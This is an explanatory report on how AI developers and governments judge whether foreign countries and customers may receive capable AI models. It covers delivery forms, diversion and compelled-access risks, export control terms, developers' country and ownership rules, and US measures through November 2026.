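# Judging whether a customer's jurisdiction is fit to receive capable AI models

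## What is judged when a developer judges a customer's jurisdiction?

Before selling a capable AI model abroad, a developer may judge the customer's jurisdiction, meaning the state whose laws and agencies can command the customer. This is usually the country where the customer has its offices, but a subsidiary in Dublin may take instructions from a parent company in another country, and that country's government can put pressure on the parent. The developer asks whether the state has courts, oversight and laws that make misuse of the model unlikely and that let someone find and correct any misuse that occurs.

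Governments have long asked a similar question about weapons, machine tools and surveillance equipment. Export control law governs which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and for what purpose. Much of the vocabulary for judging AI customers comes from that law, and some of it fits AI badly.

### Weights, APIs and five forms of delivery

If a developer misjudges a customer's jurisdiction, what it can still do depends on what it handed over. A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, its weights, a file of numbers learned in training. According to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weights and the architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine) make up the entire working model. Anyone who has a copy can run it.

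An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. With API access to a model, the user sends a prompt over the internet and receives a reply, while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this gives users the model's capability without transferring the underlying technology.

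A developer can withdraw API access at any time. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched off two of them for every customer on the day it announced a US government order restricting them. A developer cannot switch off a copy of a model's weights that someone else holds. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an adversary with the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor.

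Between full control and none there are, roughly, five forms of delivery:

1. The developer's own API. The developer opens the account, can see the traffic, sets the filters and can close the account.
2. Resale through a cloud provider. The model runs on a cloud company's servers, and the cloud company signs up the customers. What the developer knows about them depends on its contract with the reseller.
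3. In-country hosting. The model runs in a data centre inside the customer's country, with the weights physically there. The developer or its partner may still operate the machines, but the local police can reach the building.
4. Transfer of weights to one customer. The customer holds a copy and runs it alone. The developer has a contract, and whatever a court will do to enforce it.
5. Open weights. The developer publishes the file for anyone to download. There is no particular customer left to judge, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the point that developers lose control at publication.

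The order is not strict, since a carefully locked data centre abroad could leave a developer with more control than a careless reseller at home would. Even at the top of the list, the developer may not know who is using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned companies that staff and affiliates abroad may reach a model without logging in to it, because internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents contain API calls. A developer whose customer is a software company in Canada may therefore be serving that company's users, wherever they live.

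Customers also have legitimate reasons to want a form of delivery lower on the list. After the June 2026 order, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the US defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. A hospital that asks for its own copy of the weights may do so because it fears that a foreign government will turn its software off.

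### Three risks, and the evidence for each

A developer judging a country has to look for three kinds of problem, and a good record on one is weak evidence about the others.

The state may misuse the model against people. An interior ministry could run it over intercepted messages to pick out the organisers of a protest. Useful evidence includes whether a judge must approve surveillance, whether anyone outside the security services can inspect their files, and whether officials who broke the rules have ever been punished. The record of punishment deserves particular weight because it bears on whether misuse can be corrected. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) similarly state that isolated breaches of the laws of war do not necessarily reveal a country's attitude, but that a pattern of breaches, or a failure to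 punish them, is cause for serious concern.

The model may also end up with a third party. Export officials call this diversion, meaning that an item passes to a user, place or purpose other than the one approved. The state may be blameless or merely inattentive. A developer can look for a customs service that inspects cargo, a company registry that shows who owns a trading firm, and prosecutors who bring smuggling cases. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). That finding does not concern how the five governments treat their citizens, and a country with dependable courts can still be a convenient place to reship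 goods.

The customs evidence loses most of its value for AI models, because model weights don't pass through customs. The registry evidence is still useful because diversion of API access mostly means shared credentials, resale, or a shell company that opens an account for someone else, and a registry that names real owners helps expose the shell companies.

Finally, the state may take an honest customer's access, either by compulsion or by theft. Compelled access is a state's legal or practical power to make a company hand over data, equipment or cooperation. The relevant evidence is the state's security and telecommunications laws (whether an agency can issue a secret order, whether a judge reviews it and whether the company may contest it), its history of raiding or hacking firms, and the customer's own computer security. How much the state could gain depends heavily on how the model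 is delivered. The police can seize a hospital's prompts, replies and account password if it uses an API, and perhaps the model itself if the weights are stored in a local data centre.

The same country can do well on one of these assessments and badly on another. An authoritarian government with strict customs and tight control over its companies may present a fairly low risk of diversion but a very high risk of repression. A small democracy with a lax company registry could present a high risk of diversion but little risk of repression. A single grade for each country would average the two risks and hide the problem in both places.

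### Country, customer, use and owner

Suppose a public hospital and the interior ministry of the same country both ask for API access to the same model. The hospital wants to summarise patient records, and the ministry wants help with "case files". Any rating of the country gives both applicants the same score, but few developers would want to treat the two requests alike.

The applications differ first in the customer. A ministry that commands the police can do things with a capable model that a hospital has neither the power nor the motive to do. They also differ in the use, which does not always follow from the customer. The same ministry may issue passports and want the model to translate application forms, which is harmless. The hospital could, under pressure, use it to search admissions for people injured at a demonstration. The country still matters to the hospital's application, mainly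 because it affects whether the security services could force the hospital to run that search.

The owner is the easiest of the four to overlook. If the hospital belongs to a holding company controlled by the army, or to a state enterprise from a neighbouring country, different people can give it orders. Export law increasingly contains ownership rules, which treat a company as belonging to the country of its majority owners wherever it operates. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the November 2026 chip rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A data centre in Malaysia generally needs a licence to receive advanced chips, but one with an American ultimate parent is exempt, subject to reporting. An ownership rule accounts for who can give the company orders, but it does little to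 stop the host state from compelling access, since both data centres are under the same local police.

The Council of the European Union's guidelines distinguish the human-rights record of the proposed end user from that of the recipient country in general. The Council tells exporters to learn about general human-rights conditions at the destination, which it calls an important indicator of risk. It also lists warning signs about the end user, such as an "obvious relationship" with a foreign government that has a record of repression. Read literally, that sign would apply to every public hospital in a repressive state, so it works only if exporters separately assess the intended use.

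### The basic terms of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an exported item, as distinct from the purchaser and any agent who takes possession along the way. In the hospital's case, a state procurement office might sign the contract and a reseller might set up the account, but neither would be the end user. The end use is what the end user does with the item. In practice, exporters often work from a declaration, and the University of Arkansas at Little Rock's glossary defines end use as a description of how the recipient intends to use the goods. Recipients can easily lie about their intentions before the sale, or honestly change them later.

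Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes both a shipment or transmission out of the United States and the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a "deemed export". Whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export is disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

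An export licence, which EU law calls an authorisation, is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named destination or user. What is judged depends on the kind of licence. *Dual use export controls*, on the EU's legal portal EUR-Lex, describes general authorisations that cover certain destinations, including Japan, Canada and Switzerland, under stated conditions, so the decision depends mostly on the country. An individual authorisation covers one end user outside the EU for up to two years, and the exporter must tell the authorities who the end user is, where the item is going and what it is for.

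A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows of a dangerous end use or the government tells it of one. Due diligence is the exporter's own inquiry into the item, the buyer, the country and the likely use before a sale. The two depend on each other. The Council of the European Union considers an exporter "aware" of an intended misuse only when it has positive knowledge of it, and a mere possibility is not enough. That could reward exporters for not looking, so the Council adds that an exporter cannot remain passive and must take steps to learn enough to assess the risk.

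### How control lists classify an AI model

Most export control starts from a list of items defined by technical specifications, such as frequency, precision or operations per second. A model has no obvious place on such a list, but Kolja Brockmann, in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds two categories that could include one.

A model may count as software or as technology. Software is controlled if a list describes it specifically, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of exporting states coordinate their control lists, defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. The definition includes "models" alongside blueprints and formulae, but Mayer Brown traces the same word in the US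 rules back to at least 1996, when it can't have meant anything like a modern AI system. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the controlled item to reach its controlled level of performance.

The "specially designed" and "required" tests are both fairly easy to apply to a model that an arms company trained on its own labelled radar images to steer a missile. Brockmann observes that many arms producers curate their own training data, which makes the purpose visible. Basic learning algorithms would in most cases fail the "required" test because they serve almost any purpose. A large general-purpose model is harder to classify. It might help an engineer with missile guidance, but nobody designed it specially for that, and it is hard to call it required. States also read "specially designed" more or less strictly, so the same model could need a licence in one country but not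 in another. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, so the lists don't cover most open weights. Brockmann doesn't favour listing everything, because controlling all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

In January 2025, the United States added the weights of certain advanced models to its export control list. The government never enforced the entry and, according to Morrison Foerster, formally removed it in November 2026.

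A model's answers can also be controlled technology, whether or not the model is. Just Security describes a trial in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled defence data for at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, so the trial is better evidence of legal exposure than of military danger. An expert may need hours, as well as the recipient's nationality and location, to classify one such answer properly. A developer answering strangers at scale does not reliably have the time or this information.

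Because the lists fit so poorly, control depends largely on the catch-all provisions, which are narrow. They cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and military use in countries under an arms embargo. The EU's also cover repression using cyber-surveillance items, but only items designed mainly for covert surveillance of people. An interior ministry could use an ordinary general-purpose model to sort dissidents' messages without triggering any of these provisions. An EU member state may still require a licence for an unlisted item on public-security or human-rights grounds if it learns of the sale in time, but Brockmann notes that electronic transfers are much less visible to the authorities than shipments. If no official intervenes, only the developer judges the ministry and its country before the sale.

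## How do AI developers choose countries and customers today?

Developers first limit access by country. Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google each publish a list of the countries where customers may use their models. Anthropic also refuses some customers because of who owns them. It bans certain uses everywhere but relaxes some of those bans for selected governments. It released its strongest cybersecurity model only to selected organisations.

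### Lists of supported countries

A list of this kind determines eligibility by country alone. The table compares Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* with OpenAI's and Google's lists for their APIs, all as they stood between April and June 2026.

| On the list? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba | no | no | no |
| Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Burkina Faso, Niger | yes | yes | yes |
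| Mali, Ethiopia, Libya, Sudan, Eritrea | no | yes | yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | no | yes | no |
| Venezuela, Kosovo | no | no | yes |

OpenAI supports thirteen countries that Anthropic leaves out. Most of them have had a civil war or a coup in the past fifteen years, so Anthropic may have been avoiding unstable states. But it supports Burkina Faso and Niger and not neighbouring Mali, although soldiers have seized power in all three and the juntas have since formed an alliance. The quality of the courts is unlikely to explain the difference. Kosovo, which holds competitive elections, appears on one of the three lists, while Turkmenistan, one of the most closed dictatorships in the world, appears on all of them.

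The companies publish very little about their reasons. OpenAI gives none on its page and says it keeps no public list of the places it does not support. In 2025, Anthropic attributed its regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", without saying which risk applied where. In an older help page for its Gemini app, Google promised to add countries in a way consistent with local regulations and its own AI principles.

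Local regulation can keep a developer out of a well-governed country as easily as a badly governed one. When Anthropic opened its chatbot to 95 countries in 2023, VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* reported that Canada was not among them. Google's chatbot was not available there either, though ChatGPT was. All three are now available in Canada, although its courts have changed little since then. A country's absence from a developer's list is therefore poor evidence that the developer thinks badly of its government.

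A country's absence from a developer's list of supported places does not always mean the developer refuses to serve customers there. Google tells would-be customers in unlisted places to try the same models through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Its list may reflect which sales channel Google uses more than whom it trusts.

A developer's lawyers can tolerate a crude list of countries partly because the developer can cut off an API customer without going to a local court. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make its regional policy part of the contract, require customers to help verify who they are and what they are doing, and let Anthropic suspend an account when it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules. Disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and in San Francisco for everyone else. Anthropic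 would still need a local court to collect damages from a customer in Turkmenistan.

A separate clause in the same contract forbids customers to give access to people or countries where US export or sanctions law prohibits it. Because that clause already covers illegal destinations, Anthropic can use the regional policy to refuse countries that the law would let it serve.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

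A Chinese company can get around a list based on location by registering a subsidiary in Singapore and opening an account from there. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions, so the restrictions still depend on a country list.

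Anthropic's main reason for restricting Chinese-owned companies is that Chinese law can require a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. That duty reaches a foreign subsidiary through its parent, whatever the subsidiary's staff would prefer. This reasoning about subsidiaries is sound, but it also applies to any state that can make similar demands without review by an independent judge. Anthropic has offered its services in several such states. Vietnam, for example, is also a one-party state, yet a Vietnamese state enterprise with an office in Singapore would pass Anthropic's ownership test.

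Anthropic's other reason is competition. It fears that Chinese firms will distil Claude, by training their own models on its outputs, and then compete with "trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States and allied countries". A firm in a country with excellent courts could do the same, and Anthropic's terms already forbid all customers from doing so without permission. This reason therefore has more to do with commercial and national rivalry than with how a state is governed.

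The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* puts the rule's cost to Anthropic in the low hundreds of millions of dollars in global revenue, and reports that the ban also covers companies that reach Claude through cloud providers. An Anthropic executive accepted that some of the business would go to competitors. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. Anthropic probably believes at least some of its security argument if it gave up that much revenue, but it also has a commercial reason to protect its lead from distillation.

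The 50% test is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. Suppose a Chinese state fund holds 40% of a Malaysian software company and has the right to appoint its chief executive. The fund's stake is below the threshold, but the fund plainly controls the company. Anthropic's broader wording about "control" would cover this company, but Anthropic might never learn of the arrangement, because private shareholder agreements rarely appear in company registries. By November 2026 Anthropic had stated explicitly that the restriction covers both majority ownership and control, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic presents this as a clarification of the existing rule, and Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the country list was identical in May and November.

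Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, explains that employees of a company registered in an unsupported region are not allowed to use Claude, even if they live in a supported one. The rule excludes a programmer in Lisbon who works for a Moscow bank but not, at least on paper, a Russian citizen there who works for a Portuguese bank.

Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026, and may ask for a government ID and a selfie when it sees access from an unsupported area or unauthorised resale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected reports from users who had shown Chinese passports. Some said Anthropic then closed their accounts, in one case after an earlier review had approved the user. Others kept using Claude as before. Nationality is not among the published criteria, and these users may have triggered the checks in some other way,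 such as by connecting from China. A handful of complaints can't show whether reviewers treat a passport as a proxy for location, and Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by mid-November. The companies the rule was written for have more options than individuals do. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly worked around it through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

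OpenAI has given intermediaries more responsibility. From November 20, 2026, it requires approval for third-party services that connect users directly to its models, such as "routers" that pass each request to one of several models. These services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, so OpenAI partly relies on them to judge their own users.

### Banned uses, and exceptions for governments

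Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to every user in every supported country, and its rules concern how people use the models. It forbids tracking people through their movements, communications or associations without their consent, including through predictive policing and facial recognition. It also forbids identifying content to censor on a government's behalf. An interior ministry that used Claude to sort dissidents' messages would breach the policy whether it was in Turkmenistan or Norway, though most export controls would not prevent this use.

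The ban depends on someone noticing breaches. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations and can warn, slow down or cut off a user. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets and government propaganda offices that had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts. This is evidence that the monitoring catches some state misuse, and that some state bodies had gained access to Claude.

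The policy allows Anthropic to negotiate contracts with certain governmental customers that adapt its limits to "that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided that Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. Under exceptions that Anthropic announced earlier, in the period of its Claude 3 models, "carefully selected" agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, or to get early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and malicious hacking stayed in place, and the exceptions covered only models at a lower tier of Anthropic's risk scale.

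This is a judgement of customer and use together, and it is closer to an export licensing officer's review of an individual application than the country lists are. But the two published texts give little detail on how Anthropic selects an agency. "Legal authorities" works as a governance criterion in a country with strong courts, because the law that empowers an agency also limits it. But a security service that may lawfully read anyone's messages could also meet it. A useful test would also have to cover who can stop the agency when it exceeds its powers, and neither text mentions a court or a parliament.

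The first exceptions appear to have gone to US government customers. Anthropic made the announcement while placing its models in Amazon's cloud marketplace for the US intelligence community and in Amazon's cloud region for US government work.

Anthropic also runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that let customers apply for looser safeguards on work its filters would otherwise block. Eligibility depends on the applicant and the work, so a research institute does not qualify just by being in a supported country.

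### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI has a separate programme for partnerships with governments, called OpenAI for Countries, which it announced in May 2025. The company offered to help governments build data centres on their own territory, adapt ChatGPT for their citizens and finance local start-ups. Partners would in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres. OpenAI said it would coordinate the programme with the US government.

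In its announcement, OpenAI wrote of spreading "democratic AI" and gave preventing governments from using AI to amass control as an example of a democratic principle. But it did not name a minimum standard for courts, elections or surveillance law that a partner country had to meet. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that permits no political parties. The UAE's offer to host very large data centres met the programme's practical needs. Norway followed that summer. The two countries have little in common politically, but both are US security partners with plentiful energy and money to invest.

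One could defend the choice by arguing that engagement may give OpenAI and Washington some influence over how the Emirates use AI. But that is a reason to accept a partner whose governance is weak, so it can't also serve as a test of governance.

### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic could not rely on its country list for Claude Mythos Preview, which it launched in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a restricted programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that the model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unreported flaws in its first month in the programme. It could also write a working exploit at the first attempt in over 83% of cases, an ability that would be as useful to attackers as to defenders.

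Anthropic first gave access to Mythos to about 40 vetted US companies and some government bodies, and then to British financial institutions. No EU institution had access, although European banks and governments were running the software in which Mythos was finding vulnerabilities. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access. Anthropic and the European Commission met four or five times, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to argue the case in person. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get access. The two sides were still settling the conditions at that point, and neither has disclosed the reason for the delay.

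Differences in governance do not explain this order well. Denmark, Finland and Germany routinely rank above the United States in rule-of-law comparisons, and ENISA is an advisory agency with no police or spies of its own. If access had depended on the risk that a recipient would use Mythos against its own citizens, ENISA would have been among the easiest applicants to approve.

The customer's technical role explains more. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cloudflare write or operate software that much of the world depends on, so they can repair a flaw at its source, whereas an agency in Athens can't patch Windows. This is a legitimate reason to start with large technology firms, most of which happen to be American, and it doesn't require judging any country's courts.

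It does not explain why British banks came before those in the euro area, since both groups mostly use software that others make. Familiarity may explain the order, because Anthropic had already given Britain's AI safety institute early access to an earlier model for testing, and it is easier to clear a new customer in a country whose officials the company already knows. For the EU, the visible change between April and the end of May was in the amount of political pressure. The Next Web also connects that pressure to EU access, though without direct evidence from inside Anthropic.

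A more mundane explanation is that vetting takes time and Anthropic began with the companies it knew. Glasswing's later growth to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries fits this explanation reasonably well. It also fits the alliance explanation, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside because a company's existing contacts tend to follow its home country's alliances.

Anthropic could choose its countries and customers only as long as the US government allowed it. The US order of June 2026, issued within two weeks of the offer to ENISA, barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from the two models it covered, as CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported.

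### Which criteria measure governance

Very few of these criteria measure whether a state would prevent or correct misuse. Anthropic's compelled-access argument comes nearest, because it rests on what a state's agencies can legally demand from a company. But Anthropic applies it only to owners from countries already missing from its supported list, and has not published a comparison of the supported countries on the same basis. The "legal authorities" of a government customer measure governance only where the law restrains the agency. OpenAI's democratic principles describe an aim rather than a way to assess a state.

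The clauses on sanctions and exports are there because of the law, which probably also explains much of what the country lists have in common. Commercial motives are evident in the distillation argument, in Google's referral to another sales channel and in the investment that OpenAI seeks from partner states. Anthropic says explicitly that it wants to favour companies from the United States and allied countries, and alliance is the most likely reason that London came before Frankfurt in the queue for Mythos. The bans on particular uses don't depend on law, commerce or alliances, and they are the only general rules here that would separate the ministry's request from the hospital's. They would do so only after the ministry has an account and someone at the developer notices what it is doing.

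## What have governments required before AI models and chips go abroad?

A developer's own criteria matter only where the law leaves it a choice. Since January 2025 the US government has sorted foreign recipients of AI technology by country, nationality and where a company has its headquarters. China has drafted controls that depend mainly on the technology and how it leaves the country. Several of these measures deal with chips more than models, because a company with enough advanced chips can train its own capable model or run a stolen one.

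### The diffusion rule's country tiers

The Biden administration released its AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private. Exporters already needed licences to send such chips to China and other countries that Washington considered risky. The new rule extended that requirement to the whole world and told officials to treat applications differently according to the destination. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes what amounted to three tiers:

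1. Eighteen favoured places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Officials would presume approval, and many buyers could use an exception that spared them a licence application.
2. Most of the rest of the world. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its quota for 2025 to 2027, and refuse after that.
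3. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea. Officials would presume denial.

The quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, scores a little under 16,000, so each country could install about 50,000 of them. Some single data centres hold more than that. A government could double its quota by giving the US government formal assurances.

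The rule's stated aim was to put large clusters of chips in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. The choice of the eighteen top-tier members suggests that officials also considered other factors. Nearly all eighteen are formal US allies, but so are Poland, Portugal and Estonia, which were placed in the middle tier. Some of the eighteen are indispensable to chipmaking, which explains the inclusion of Taiwan and the Netherlands better than that of Spain. The quality of a country's courts can't have counted for much, since Estonia and Turkmenistan started with the same quota.

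A company kept its home country's tier wherever it operated, so a data centre in Denmark could not use the exception if its parent company was headquartered in Singapore.

### The diffusion rule on weights and data centres

The control on weights applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and it exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved, presumably because there is little point in controlling a model's weights when anyone can download a better model.

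There was no middle tier for weights. Officials would presume denial for any end user that was headquartered, or had a parent headquartered, outside the eighteen places. A Swiss hospital could have bought chips within Switzerland's quota, but it would probably not have got its own copy of a leading American model to run on them. Inside the favoured group, a recipient could use the exception only if it stored the weights in a facility that met standards for cybersecurity, physical protection and staff vetting. This condition was sensible, because a thief can copy weights from a badly guarded server in Canada as easily as from one in Kenya. The control covered copies of the weights, so foreign customers could still send prompts to a model on American servers.

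The rule also offered authorisations to companies that wanted to build large data centres abroad. A company from one of the eighteen places could obtain a "universal" authorisation, which let it build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from middle-tier countries could apply for a "national" authorisation, which covered one country at a time and came with its own quota.

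Officials would have vetted these applicants on criteria that, according to King & Spalding, included a record of meeting security standards or a credible plan to do so, compliance with US export law, respect for human rights, ties to military or intelligence bodies, dealings with companies from embargoed countries, and dependence on Chinese network equipment. An authorised company had to account for its chips twice a year and make sure they did not support activities that enable human rights abuses. These requirements addressed a recipient's likely behaviour more directly than the tiers did. But the human-rights criterion applied to the company, and a cloud provider that respects human rights may still rent computing power to a police force that does not.

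None of this took effect. Most obligations were due to begin on May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US partners. No official ever had to decide whether a particular cloud company respected human rights, so the criteria are untested.

Under an older requirement that survived, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the diffusion rule only moved this test to a different part of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026 that the requirement still applied.

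The United States has loosened its restrictions even on the bottom tier. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that American buyers have enough supply, that the recipient has adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. These conditions protect American customers and keep the chips in the buyer's hands, but they don't limit what the buyer does with them.

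### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the review could last up to 30 days, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model and released it on June 9 in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

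On June 12, after learning of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On June 30 the government lifted the controls, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

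The order restricted access by nationality, which was a poor proxy for danger. A Canadian security engineer at a Boston hospital lost access to Fable 5, while an American criminal in Dubai would have kept it if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners. The order also treated British and North Korean citizens alike. If the safeguards really were too weak, they were also too weak to stop Americans from misusing the model.

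The dispute's resolution supports this reading. Between June 12 and June 30, Anthropic trained an additional filter against the reported technique, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards. Anthropic also offered the government more testing before future releases. These steps changed the model and its supervision, but nothing about the foreign users had changed when the government restored their access.

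The order went to a single company. The Bureau of Industry and Security often sends "is informed" letters, which tell a named company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Nvidia has received them about sales to China. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer discusses the directive alongside these letters but doesn't call it one. Officials can send a letter quickly, which matters when they believe a model is dangerous, but it need not give reasons that others can examine. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic was also in litigation with the government over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The litigation doesn't show that the June order was a reprisal, but a published rule for every developer would have raised less suspicion.

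### Does hosted access count as an export?

The Commerce Department's authority over exports applies only when something is exported, and opinions its Bureau of Industry and Security issued from 2009 to 2014 hold that remote use of hosted software is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that this position holds only if the foreign user cannot download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. A customer who only sends prompts to Fable 5 appears to meet these conditions.

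The best argument for the government's side is that a capable model, unlike the hosted software in those opinions, can write out controlled technology on request. Just Security argues that the legal definitions depend on what the information is, regardless of whether an engineer or a model produced it. On this view the developer is the exporter, since it decides who gets access. Civil liability is also strict, so a developer could be responsible even for an answer that a user obtained by trickery.

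This argument justifies a much narrower restriction than the June directive imposed. It covers only a particular answer that contains controlled technology, which it treats as an export, while the directive also stopped a foreigner from asking Fable 5 to summarise a novel. Under this argument, officials must also consider the recipient. As Just Security points out, the same information may need no licence when it goes to a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden to a Russian in Russia.

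A developer could also argue that the control was futile. US regulations allow the bureau to relax a control when comparable items are available abroad. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the results that had alarmed the government. But the bureau does not have to relax anything, and officials could reply that they were worried about what else the same technique might unlock. The old opinions do not settle the matter in Anthropic's favour either, because they are an agency's reading of its own regulations, which it can revise, and American courts tend to be cautious about second-guessing the executive on national security.

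Anthropic cooperated and did not sue. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had seriously hurt its business. Its complaint was public by June 24, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. That gave government lawyers an obvious argument that the court had nothing left to decide, although courts sometimes hear such cases when an order is likely to recur and would end before a challenge could be decided.

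Congress could settle whether the Commerce Department has the power to control remote use of restricted technology. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, which lapsed in the Senate, and passed a new version in January 2026. The bills would let the department control remote use much as it controls shipments. Until one becomes law, they make it harder for the government to argue that it already has this power, since a judge may ask why the department would need the bill, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to settle an argument.

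### The November 2026 chip rule

In its next measure, an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security avoided the question of whether remote use is an export by regulating chips according to what the data centre will do with them. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that an overseas data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. This closes most of the gap that let a data centre in Malaysia rent American chips to a Chinese AI lab without a licence, even though shipping the chips to Beijing would have needed one.

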